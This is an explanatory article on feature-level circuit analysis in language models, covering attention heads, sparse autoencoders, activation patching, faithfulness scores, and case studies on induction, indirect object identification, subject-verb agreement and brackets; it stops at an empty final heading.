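# What feature-level circuit analysis has revealed about mechanisms in language models

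## Circuits, attention heads and sparse features

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining and altering its internal parts. Much of the work on language models uses small tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", working out which of two people received a bag, or closing a bracket. Each task has one right answer, and researchers can write thousands of versions and measure how the answer shifts when they change part of the model.

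The first detailed explanations of these tasks were based on attention heads, units that carry information from one word to another. Since 2023 researchers have also traced the tasks through sparse features, directions in a model's internal activity that tend to have one readable meaning. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports calls for the field's claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. Feature-level work especially needs that standard, because a feature with a readable name can look like a discovery when the name only describes something researchers already knew about.

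### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, gives every possible next token a score, or logit. The models in these studies are transformers. At each token, a transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as a code for the token and to which each layer adds its output. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and writes to it through another, while the stream itself does no processing. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a part in layer 3 can send a signal straight to layer 9.

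A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head's output at token $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$ and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight, the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The weights come from matching a "query" vector at the current token against a "key" vector at each token up to that point. This query–key half of the head settles where it looks. The matrices $W_V W_O$, the output–value half, settle what the head copies from there. Two heads can look at the same noun while one copies the word and the other only whether it is plural.

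Elhage and colleagues use this separation by recording all the attention weights in one run of the model, then holding them fixed in a second. In a model without MLP blocks, the scores for the next token are then a linear function of the input tokens, which makes them far easier to analyze.

The MLP block processes each token separately. It maps the residual stream to a larger hidden layer, whose coordinates are called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and maps the result back. Ferrando and colleagues write the block's output as a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron individually, researchers have some reason to hope that single neurons are interpretable. This reason doesn't apply to single coordinates in the residual stream, because rotating that space, along with the matrices that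 read from and write to it, would not change the model's behavior.

### What a circuit is and how to test one

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph, with its parts as nodes and the interactions between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for one behaviour. The paper's circuit for a task about names contains 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

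A head's attention pattern can suggest what it does, but a researcher has to intervene on the head to show that the model depends on it. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero or an average and measures how much the model's performance drops. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average. Replacing an activation with its average over similar prompts removes only the information that varies between them. If every prompt calls for a name, mean ablation removes a head's information about which name to output but keeps its information that a name is due. The choice of replacement therefore affects which task the circuit explains. A circuit for both determining that a name is due and choosing the right one will contain more components than a circuit for only choosing the name.

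Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the output of one MLP block on the first prompt, substitutes it for that block's output on the second, and compares the scores of "Paris" and "Rome". If "Paris" gains, the block carries something about which landmark the sentence names. Both prompts are in English and call for a place, so the comparison doesn't identify parts of the model that deal only with those facts.

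That control also makes patching miss some parts of a circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than patching, because the paper's patching experiments could not detect parts whose activity varies between prompt pairs but not within a pair.

The direction of patching also matters. Patching from a corrupted prompt into a clean one shows whether a part is necessary for the behaviour, and patching from clean into corrupted shows whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests only for necessity will miss both. GPT-2 small has such backup heads for the name task.

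### From heads to features

A circuit of attention heads shows which heads matter and which tokens they attend to. It often doesn't show what information they pass on, and the heads themselves are hard to interpret. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. Neurons are no easier to interpret, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

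One likely reason that single neurons mix meanings is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few features are active at once. Superposition is probably not the only cause. Bricken and colleagues work through a toy model with a single on-off neuron and four possible inputs, only one of which occurs at a time. The model predicts better when its neuron fires for two of the inputs than when it fires for one, so a neuron can mix meanings even without superposition.

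If meanings lie along combinations of neurons, the unit to look for is a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that searches for such directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, setting any negative ones to zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero; in Kissane and colleagues' SAEs, fewer than 20 features were often active at a time. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the outcome as

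$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $f_i(x)$ the strength of feature $i$, $v_i$ its direction, $b$ a constant bias and $\varepsilon(x)$ the SAE error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Including the error makes the equation exact, so Marks and colleagues can treat features and errors as parts of the model and build circuits from them without changing what the model computes. In their SAEs, the errors made up 1–15% of the variance. When an error term matters for a task, part of the mechanism remains uninterpreted.

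Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation vector, including one in the residual stream. Elsewhere, the word means a coordinate of an MLP block's hidden layer.

### Estimating what each feature does

Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation has coordinates, for three kinds of activation in every layer. Patching that many features one by one would take far too long. The quantity they want for each is its indirect effect,

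$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

which is how much a metric $m$ moves when a researcher runs the clean prompt but forces activation $a$ to its value from the patch prompt. With "The teacher" as the clean prompt and "The teachers" as the patch, $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A common choice of metric is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one.

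Attribution replaces the experiment with an estimate,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

or slope times distance. If a feature's strength rises from 0 to 3 between the prompts, and the metric climbs by 0.4 per unit at the starting point, the estimate is 1.2. Two forward runs of the model and one backward run give the figure for every feature at once.

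The estimate is inaccurate where the slope changes between the two activation values. Marks and colleagues found that it understated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so they instead used gradients from ten points between the values. Even then, attribution only identifies candidates, and firm evidence requires carrying out the intervention.

### Faithfulness and completeness

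A list of influential features is not yet an explanation of the behaviour. To see how much of it a circuit $C$ covers, Marks and colleagues compute its faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's average score, $m(C)$ the score with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with everything ablated.

In a hypothetical example, the full model has a logit difference of 5, the fully ablated model has 1, and the circuit alone has 4. Faithfulness is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.75. To test completeness, researchers ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the model, and apply the same formula, where a lower score is better. If the logit difference falls to 1.4, the score is 0.1, so very little of the ability lies outside the circuit. If it falls only to 3, the score is 0.5, and the researchers have missed another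 route to the answer. A circuit can score well on faithfulness and badly on completeness.

Wang and colleagues used both terms somewhat differently. Their faithfulness score has no ablated baseline, so the same invented circuit would score 4/5, or 80%. Their completeness criterion is stricter, requiring the circuit and the whole model to perform alike even after any subset of the circuit's parts is removed from both.

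These scores depend heavily on the method used to measure them. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the name circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. They varied whether they ablated parts or the connections between parts, whether they used averages or patched values, and which tokens they ablated. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

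A faithfulness score above 1 (100%) means that the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, traces some of the confusion about faithfulness to the use of the term for two different aims. A researcher looking for the parts that help with a task wants the highest score, while one looking for every part that matters, including harmful ones, wants a score of exactly 1. Comparing a faithfulness of 0.7 in one study with 0.8 in another is mostly pointless unless the metric, prompts and ablation match.

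### The three tasks

To handle subject–verb agreement across a relative clause, the model must continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" and not "do". The nearest noun, "managers", is plural, so the model has to retain the information that "athlete" is singular through the clause.

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model must complete a sentence with the correct name. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" should end with "Mary". This prompt is IO-first because the indirect object, Mary, is named before the subject, John. Swapping the names in the opening clause makes it S-first. Papers often call these orders ABBA and BABA, respectively.

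The remaining task is keeping track of earlier text, which takes two forms. The first is closing brackets. After "max(3, min(4, 5)", one bracket is still open, and the model should be able to close it. The second is induction, which means predicting B after A because B followed A earlier. For example, if "blackboard" has already appeared and the text now reads "black", the model can predict "board".

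### Relabelling, refinement or new mechanism

Suppose head-level work on agreement found a head, A, that attends from the verb to the subject, and showed that ablating A ruins agreement. Someone then trains an SAE on A's output and finds a feature that fires for plural subjects. If the study shows only that removing this feature ruins agreement, it relabels the earlier finding, because anyone who knew about A would have expected this. The study would refine the earlier account if it claimed that A sends the subject's number but not its identity, and showed that swapping this one direction between two prompts changes the verb's number and nothing else. That would specify what a signal between known parts contains. If the study showed that half of the effect bypasses A through an MLP block that nobody had implicated, it would have found a new mechanism, meaning a step or route absent from the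 earlier account.

A feature account is more than a relabelling of the head account only if it predicts the result of at least one intervention that the head account does not. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical framework for the field, requires any valid explanation to be falsifiable and to describe causes and mechanisms, and a readable label alone meets neither requirement.

A result is also more convincing if researchers can confirm it without the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. In one case, with 131,000 features for an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries shared just 30% of their features. Mueller and colleagues found SAE features no better than raw coordinates for locating the variables that drive a model's answers, and a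 supervised method did best in their comparison. So a mechanism that shows up in only one dictionary may be partly an artefact of that dictionary. In the imaginary case, patching the whole of head A between sentences that differ only in the subject's number would be a fair check.

A final check on a feature circuit is whether other units, such as neurons or whole heads, show the same mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations, so high faithfulness does not single out one explanation. Agreement between units is better evidence, but only when the prompts match. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports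 that circuits found on variants of one task can overlap little and poorly explain the model's behaviour on each other's prompts, so two studies that report different mechanisms may both be right about the prompts they used.

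## What interventions on heads and neurons had already shown

Researchers had studied these tasks by ablating and patching heads and neurons before feature-level studies of them began to appear. They had a detailed circuit for the name task, a two-step mechanism for induction, a partial picture of agreement, and little beyond a toy model for brackets. These results are the baseline for the feature-level studies.

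### Induction: one head prepares the text for another

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer transformers without MLP blocks. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "blackboard" and later reaches "black" again. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the token after it, so the residual stream at "board" records that the previous token was "black". In the second layer, the induction head at the second "black" attends to "board" because "black" preceded it, and raises the score of "board" as the next token.

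The first head changes the keys that the second head searches through. In simplified form, the induction head's attention score from token $i$ to an earlier token $j$ is

$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx e_i\, W\, e_{j-1}^{\top}$$

where $e_i$ is the vector that encodes token $i$, and $W$ combines the query–key matrices of the induction head with the output–value matrices of the previous-token head. If $W$ gives high values when its two inputs are the same token, the head lands one step after the earlier match. Elhage and colleagues examined the weights of their model and found that $W$ did have this matching property. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, and the heads also worked on repeated strings of random tokens, where normal word statistics are no help.

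Such weight analysis is much harder in large models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must raise that token's score. The researchers followed 34 models through training. Induction heads formed during a short period early on, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too.

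In small models, Olsson and colleagues also ablated the heads and saw the ability shrink, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported ablations in models of intermediate size. With all induction heads set to zero, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

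The two-head explanation is incomplete even in a tiny model. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested it in a two-layer network by replacing every activation the explanation treats as irrelevant with one from another text. The induction heads could then use only the current token for their queries, the previous-token head for their keys and the attended token for what they copied. Under these restrictions the model kept 35% of the benefit that its induction heads normally provide. Restricting only the copied content left 90%, restricting only the keys 79%, and restricting only the queries 51%, so the explanation is weakest for the queries. Versions that let the queries and keys use the last three tokens and several other first-layer heads recovered 86% to 91%.

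One induction head would be enough to carry out the rule, yet models have many. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured how much attention each head in Llama 3 8B gives to the correct token in repeated random text. About 3% of the heads averaged 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. Kissane and colleagues call it a long-standing open question why models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads. Part of the difficulty may be that these heads are identified by their behavior on random tokens, where heads that behave differently on ordinary prose could look identical. Head-level work left open whether a model's induction heads do different jobs.

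### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

Induction heads also appear, with a different function, in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Across 100,000 prompts for this task, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit's 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

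To find them, Wang and colleagues developed path patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later part of the model, so it can't separate a direct effect on the answer from one that passes through other heads. Path patching isolates the direct connection between a sender head and a chosen receiver, such as the queries of a later head:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, saving the activations.
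2. Rerun the original prompt with every head held at its original value, except the sender, which takes its value from the other version. The MLP blocks recompute as usual.
3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert only that recorded input, and measure the logit difference.

A large drop means the connection matters. The researchers began with the heads that write directly to the output, then looked for the heads that feed those, and continued backwards through the model.

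The table lists what they found, using "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" as the prompt. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Token after the first "John" | First "John" | Records which token came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat |
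| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Token after the first "John" | Signals the same thing by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Copies the name to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of the name |
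| Backup name-mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Final "to" | Varies | Takes over when the name-movers are ablated |

The evidence for the name-mover heads is the most direct. They give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at various names through each head's output–value matrices and looked at which tokens this promoted. The input name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative heads passed the same test when the sign was reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

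Ablating all three name-movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers labelled eight of these heads backup name-movers. Four closely resemble the regular name-movers, while the rest behave in various ways. The researchers suggest that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, may have produced this redundancy, but they did not test the idea.

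The name-movers attend to "Mary" because of the S-inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues patched the connection from these heads to the name-movers' queries, the name-movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on what the duplicate-token and induction heads write at the second "John". In ordinary text, an induction head at the second "John" would promote whatever word followed the first. Here its output points to the first "John", and the researchers did not investigate how.

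#### Token signal and positional signal

An S-inhibition head could steer attention away from "John" by passing on the name (a token signal) or its location (a positional signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all four S-inhibition heads with their output on altered prompts. Using random new names in the same places preserved the positional signal and made the token signal irrelevant, which lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the two names in the opening clause preserved the token signal but inverted the positional one. The logit difference then fell to −0.99, so the model favored "John".

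A simple sum approximates all six combinations that they tried:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each $S$ is 1 when the signal is correct and −1 when it is inverted, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the names are unrelated. Position has more than twice the effect of the name itself. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference.

The positional signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their output from prompts with altered positions caused a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads did, while changing the names and keeping the positions caused one less than 8% as large. Adding words to the start of the sentence made no difference, which is evidence that the signal does not encode absolute position. Wang and colleagues expected it to mostly encode the distance between the two mentions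 of "John", but they had no complete answer.

#### How well the circuit held up

The circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives it a faithfulness of 87%. High faithfulness alone doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads lost only 0.1, although those heads are known to affect the answer. In a harder test, for completeness, Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or a whole class, from both the circuit and the full model, and the two still performed alike. But a search for the most damaging sets found some that left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

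Variengien, who co-wrote the paper, later applied a stricter test that preserved particular connections between heads and replaced the rest with activations from prompts with other names. The circuit retained about 50% of the logit difference, and 22% in a version that preserved fewer connections. Results varied widely between prompts. Variengien concluded that the explanation was not as good as the original score had suggested, but was still one of the best small sets of paths for describing the task.

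The circuit did help predict errors on new prompts. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, then repeating the correct name, "Mary", as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

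The study treated MLP blocks as black boxes. Ablating any single block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these later blocks together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The study did not explain what the positional signal contains or what the MLP blocks do.

### Agreement: scattered neurons and one number direction

Work on subject-verb agreement began with neurons. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) compared six sentence structures in Transformer-XL, XLNet and several sizes of GPT-2. In two of the structures, the verb directly follows its subject, as in "The athlete confuses". The other four separate them with one adverb, two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause. The paper's "neurons" are the coordinates of a layer's activation vector, which has 768 coordinates in GPT-2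 small.

For each prompt they computed $y$, the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. They then patched one neuron $z$ with its value from the same prompt with the subject's number switched. The neuron's effect is the average relative change,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_z}{y} - 1\right]$$

where $y_z$ is the ratio after the intervention. If changing a neuron raises the ratio from 0.010 to 0.012, for example, its effect is 0.2.

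In GPT-2, the effects of the most influential neurons followed two patterns. When the verb came right after its subject, the effects grew steadily towards the last layers. When anything separated the two, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as two agreement mechanisms, one for adjacent words and one for separated ones. Transformer-XL showed the same split, while XLNet showed a single pattern for all structures, perhaps because its training presents words in many different orders. The difference in which layers matter suggests that the computation also differs, but doesn't establish it.

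The researchers also tested whether the same neurons handle different structures by measuring the overlap between the top 5% of neurons in each layer for each structure. In GPT-2 Medium, structures that share grammatical properties, such as a relative clause or an intervening noun, tended to share more neurons. In Transformer-XL, the overlap depended more on whether the intervening noun was singular or plural than on the type of phrase containing it. These comparisons use the layer in each model that best matched the expected similarities, so they probably overstate how closely overlap generally follows grammatical similarity.

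A prepositional phrase between subject and verb, which contains another noun, weakened the preference for the correct verb form, but two adverbs that put the same distance between them did not. In every structure, GPT-2 Medium preferred the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones, so the plural form may be its default. Finlayson and colleagues changed neurons one at a time, which can miss effects that depend on several neurons together, and their interventions on attention heads gave no consistent results.

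Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found an important head in Google's Gemma 2B. Their paper came out in the same year as the feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, but it uses no SAE. The English prompts contain a relative clause whose verb comes directly after "that", such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager", with "has" or "have" as the next word. In "The athlete that the managers like", the clause's subject comes between "that" and the verb.

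Patching each head at the last token showed that head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect on the verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà then examined its outputs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction cleanly separated singular from plural subjects. MLP neuron 2069 in the same layer responds to this signal. Gemma's neurons can take large negative values as well as positive ones. This neuron is positive when the subject is plural, which promotes forms such as "are" and "were", and negative when the subject is singular, which promotes "is", "has" and "was".

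The model relied on the same head for Spanish sentences. Adding the number direction from the English data to the head's output made the model choose plural verbs after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. The other likely next words stayed mostly the same, which suggests the direction is fairly specific to number. The model also relied more on the MLP block in layer 17 for Spanish than for English. One neuron in that block fires only for plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each had a comparable head, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the number of the Spanish verb only when the subject was plural.

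The number direction is already a refinement, and an SAE feature for "plural subject" at the same point in Gemma would mostly be a new name for it. The evidence covers one family of models and two languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) later compared more languages and found that influential heads shared by two languages tend to have similar attention patterns in both. It was less clear whether different constructions share heads, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still describes this question as largely unexplored.

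The head in Gemma 2B attends broadly over the sentence, with no strong focus on the subject. Patching also showed that the word "that" and the verb after it receive information from the subject in the middle layers, so the subject's grammatical number may reach the head partly through the words of the clause. The account did not explain how the model selects the right noun's number and carries it across the clause.

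### Brackets: a toy model

Before 2024, the detailed work on brackets was on a small transformer trained only to judge whether a string of parentheses was balanced. The model had three layers with two heads each. One head in the first layer averaged over all the parentheses from a given position to the end of the string, which gave the proportion that were open. MLP blocks then checked that this proportion was exactly half for the whole string and did not exceed half from any position onwards. Heads in the later layers carried the results to the position where the model classified the string.

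Swapping activations between strings that agreed on these tests preserved about 90% of the model's performance, which supports the general outline. More detailed claims about how the parts represented the information had weaker support, and swaps based on the most specific version preserved 72%.

This mechanism is hard to carry over to a language model, because the toy model processed the string in both directions and classified it as a whole, while a language model processes text from left to right and has to predict at each token whether to close a bracket. *Failure by Interference*, a later study of models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, found a less orderly arrangement in which many heads and neurons independently promote a bracket, some reliably and others not. Errors occur when the unreliable ones outweigh the rest. Work on brackets before 2024 did not explain how an ordinary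 language model keeps track of which brackets still need closing.

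## An attribution graph for agreement across a relative clause

The neuron and head studies had not explained how a model makes a verb agree with "athlete" when "that the managers like" comes between them. Marks and colleagues studied this with an attribution graph, a map of the features that influence the verb and the connections between them. The graph keeps only the features and connections with the largest estimated effects. Their 2024 paper covers Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with 70 million parameters. The 2025 ICLR conference version adds Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers.

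### Sentence pairs and dictionaries

Marks and colleagues adapted their sentences from the data of Finlayson and colleagues and used four types.

| Sentence type | Example prompt | Verb forms compared | Words between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are | None |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like | None |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do | "that the managers like" |
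| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have | "near the cars" |

The verb that follows "The athlete that the managers" has "managers" as its subject, so it comes directly after its subject even though the sentence contains a relative clause.

Each prompt has a partner that differs only in the number of the subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like" and "The athletes that the managers like". The metric compares the log probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms. Because only the subject's number changes, patching between partners identifies parts of the model whose activity depends on it.

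For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs: one on the embeddings, which are the vectors that encode the tokens before the first layer, and, for each of the six layers, one each on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream. The activation vectors have 512 coordinates, and each SAE has 32,768 features. They trained the SAEs on about two billion tokens of general text. Nothing in this training singled out grammar, so any feature for plural subjects emerged without a researcher specifying it.

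### From activations to a graph

Building the graph takes four steps:

1. Rewrite every activation as its features plus the SAE error, and run both prompts of a pair.
2. Estimate how much each feature and each error affects the choice of verb, and average the estimates over many pairs.
3. Keep the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a node threshold.
4. Estimate the effect of each connection between nodes, and keep those above an edge threshold.

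All sentences of one type follow the same template, so the researchers could treat each position separately. A feature that matters at both "athlete" and "like" counts as two nodes.

The ten-point gradient method behind the node estimates is called integrated gradients:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = \alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

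Here $\alpha$ takes the values 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. Suppose a feature's strength rises from 0 to 3 between the prompts, but a later part of the model responds only above a strength of 1, and then adds 1 to the metric for each further unit. The true effect is 2. The slope at the starting point is 0, so simple attribution gives 0. Six of the ten sampled points lie above 1, so integrated gradients gives 0.6 × 3, or 1.8. Integrated gradients is more accurate but slower, because it can't handle two nodes at once when one feeds the other.

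For an edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$, the estimate is

$$\nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

where $\nabla_u d$ treats every node between $u$ and $d$ as a constant. The formula multiplies how much the change in $u$ directly alters $d$ by how much $d$ matters for the verb. It takes its slopes from the clean prompt alone. Marks and colleagues checked their node estimates against exact effects on 30 relative-clause prompts. They did not report the same check for edges, which rely on one-point slopes, so the graph may understate connections from the earliest layers.

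### A hundred nodes against 1,500 neurons

A lower node threshold gives a larger circuit. Marks and colleagues varied the threshold and measured each circuit's faithfulness on held-out sentence pairs. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, averaged over the four sentence types. With the same procedure on neurons, they needed about 1,500 to account for half. *RelP* (2025) repeated the comparison with another attribution method on three of the sentence types and found about the same counts. Because it used the same SAEs, the agreement supports the ranking of the nodes but provides little evidence about the SAEs themselves.

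The apparent size of the gap depends on what counts as one unit. Marks and colleagues count coordinates of the residual stream and attention output as neurons, along with MLP coordinates, so their figure of 1,500 is not an estimate of how many neurons in the usual sense the task requires. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced the main channel for agreement in the larger Pythia-1B to just 18 MLP neurons and one attention head.

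In the feature circuits, an SAE error counts as one node even though it is a vector of 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also tested circuits without the errors. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP dictionaries did moderate damage, while removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach.

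The quality of the dictionaries partly explains the difference. Replacing a single attention output with its SAE reconstruction raised the model's average loss on ordinary text by 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the layer. The increase was 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs and 0.24 to 0.58 for the residual stream, where any information lost in the reconstruction is also unavailable to every later layer.

The faithfulness scores also leave out the start of the model. Parts in the early layers tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. A circuit found with "athlete" could lack an early feature that matters for a sentence about secretaries. Marks and colleagues therefore skipped the first third of each model, so in Pythia-70M they measured faithfulness from layer 2 on, counting from 0. The scores mostly reflect how the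 model uses the subject's number, and much less how it gets that number from the noun.

Feature circuits did very well on completeness. Ablating only a few of their nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every SAE error left in place, whereas the same result required ablating hundreds of neurons. This shows that those few nodes are necessary, but it is weak evidence about the route the information takes, because a handful of features just before the output could have this effect regardless of what the earlier layers did.

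### From "athlete" to "does"

Marks and colleagues manually annotated a small circuit for agreement across a relative clause. They used a node threshold of 0.1 and an edge threshold of 0.01, which left 86 nodes. The circuit works as follows for "The athlete that the managers like", paired with "The athletes that the managers like".

The opening "The" has no node in the graph. The two prompts are identical up to that point, so there is nothing to patch.

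Features at "athlete" detect whether the noun is singular or plural. They appear in the embeddings and then in the MLP blocks and residual stream up to layer 4. The circuit then splits into two pathways.

In the direct pathway, the features for the subject's number promote matching verb forms in general, without involving the relative clause. The model predicts the verb at "like", four tokens after "athlete", so an attention head must carry the number directly between those two tokens.

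The boundary pathway passes through "that", where features in layers 2 and 3 respond to words that open a relative clause or a prepositional phrase. These features help attention move the number to the end of the clause.

The annotated account has no step at "the" or "managers". The pathways meet at "like", in attention output and residual stream features in layers 4 and 5 that Marks and colleagues call verb form discriminators. These features promote "does" over "do", or the reverse if the subject is plural.

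The labels for the features at "that" are incomplete. The word "that" opens a relative clause in both prompts, so a feature that detected only this would have the same strength in both. Its estimated effect would be zero, and it would not be in the graph. Every node at "that" must therefore vary with the number of "athlete". Either these features combine the two facts, as in "a plural noun has just been followed by a clause", or the annotators noticed the clause boundary and missed the number.

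The noun "managers" is plural in both prompts, so a part of the model that responds only to that word has no estimated effect either, however strongly it pushes towards the wrong verb. The graph therefore shows how the subject's number reaches the end of the clause, but not how the model keeps the plural "managers" from determining the verb.

The graph also does not identify the attention heads involved. The attention SAEs work on the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so a feature can show that attention brought the subject's number to "like", but not which head did so or why it attended to the right token.

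### Shared features across sentence types

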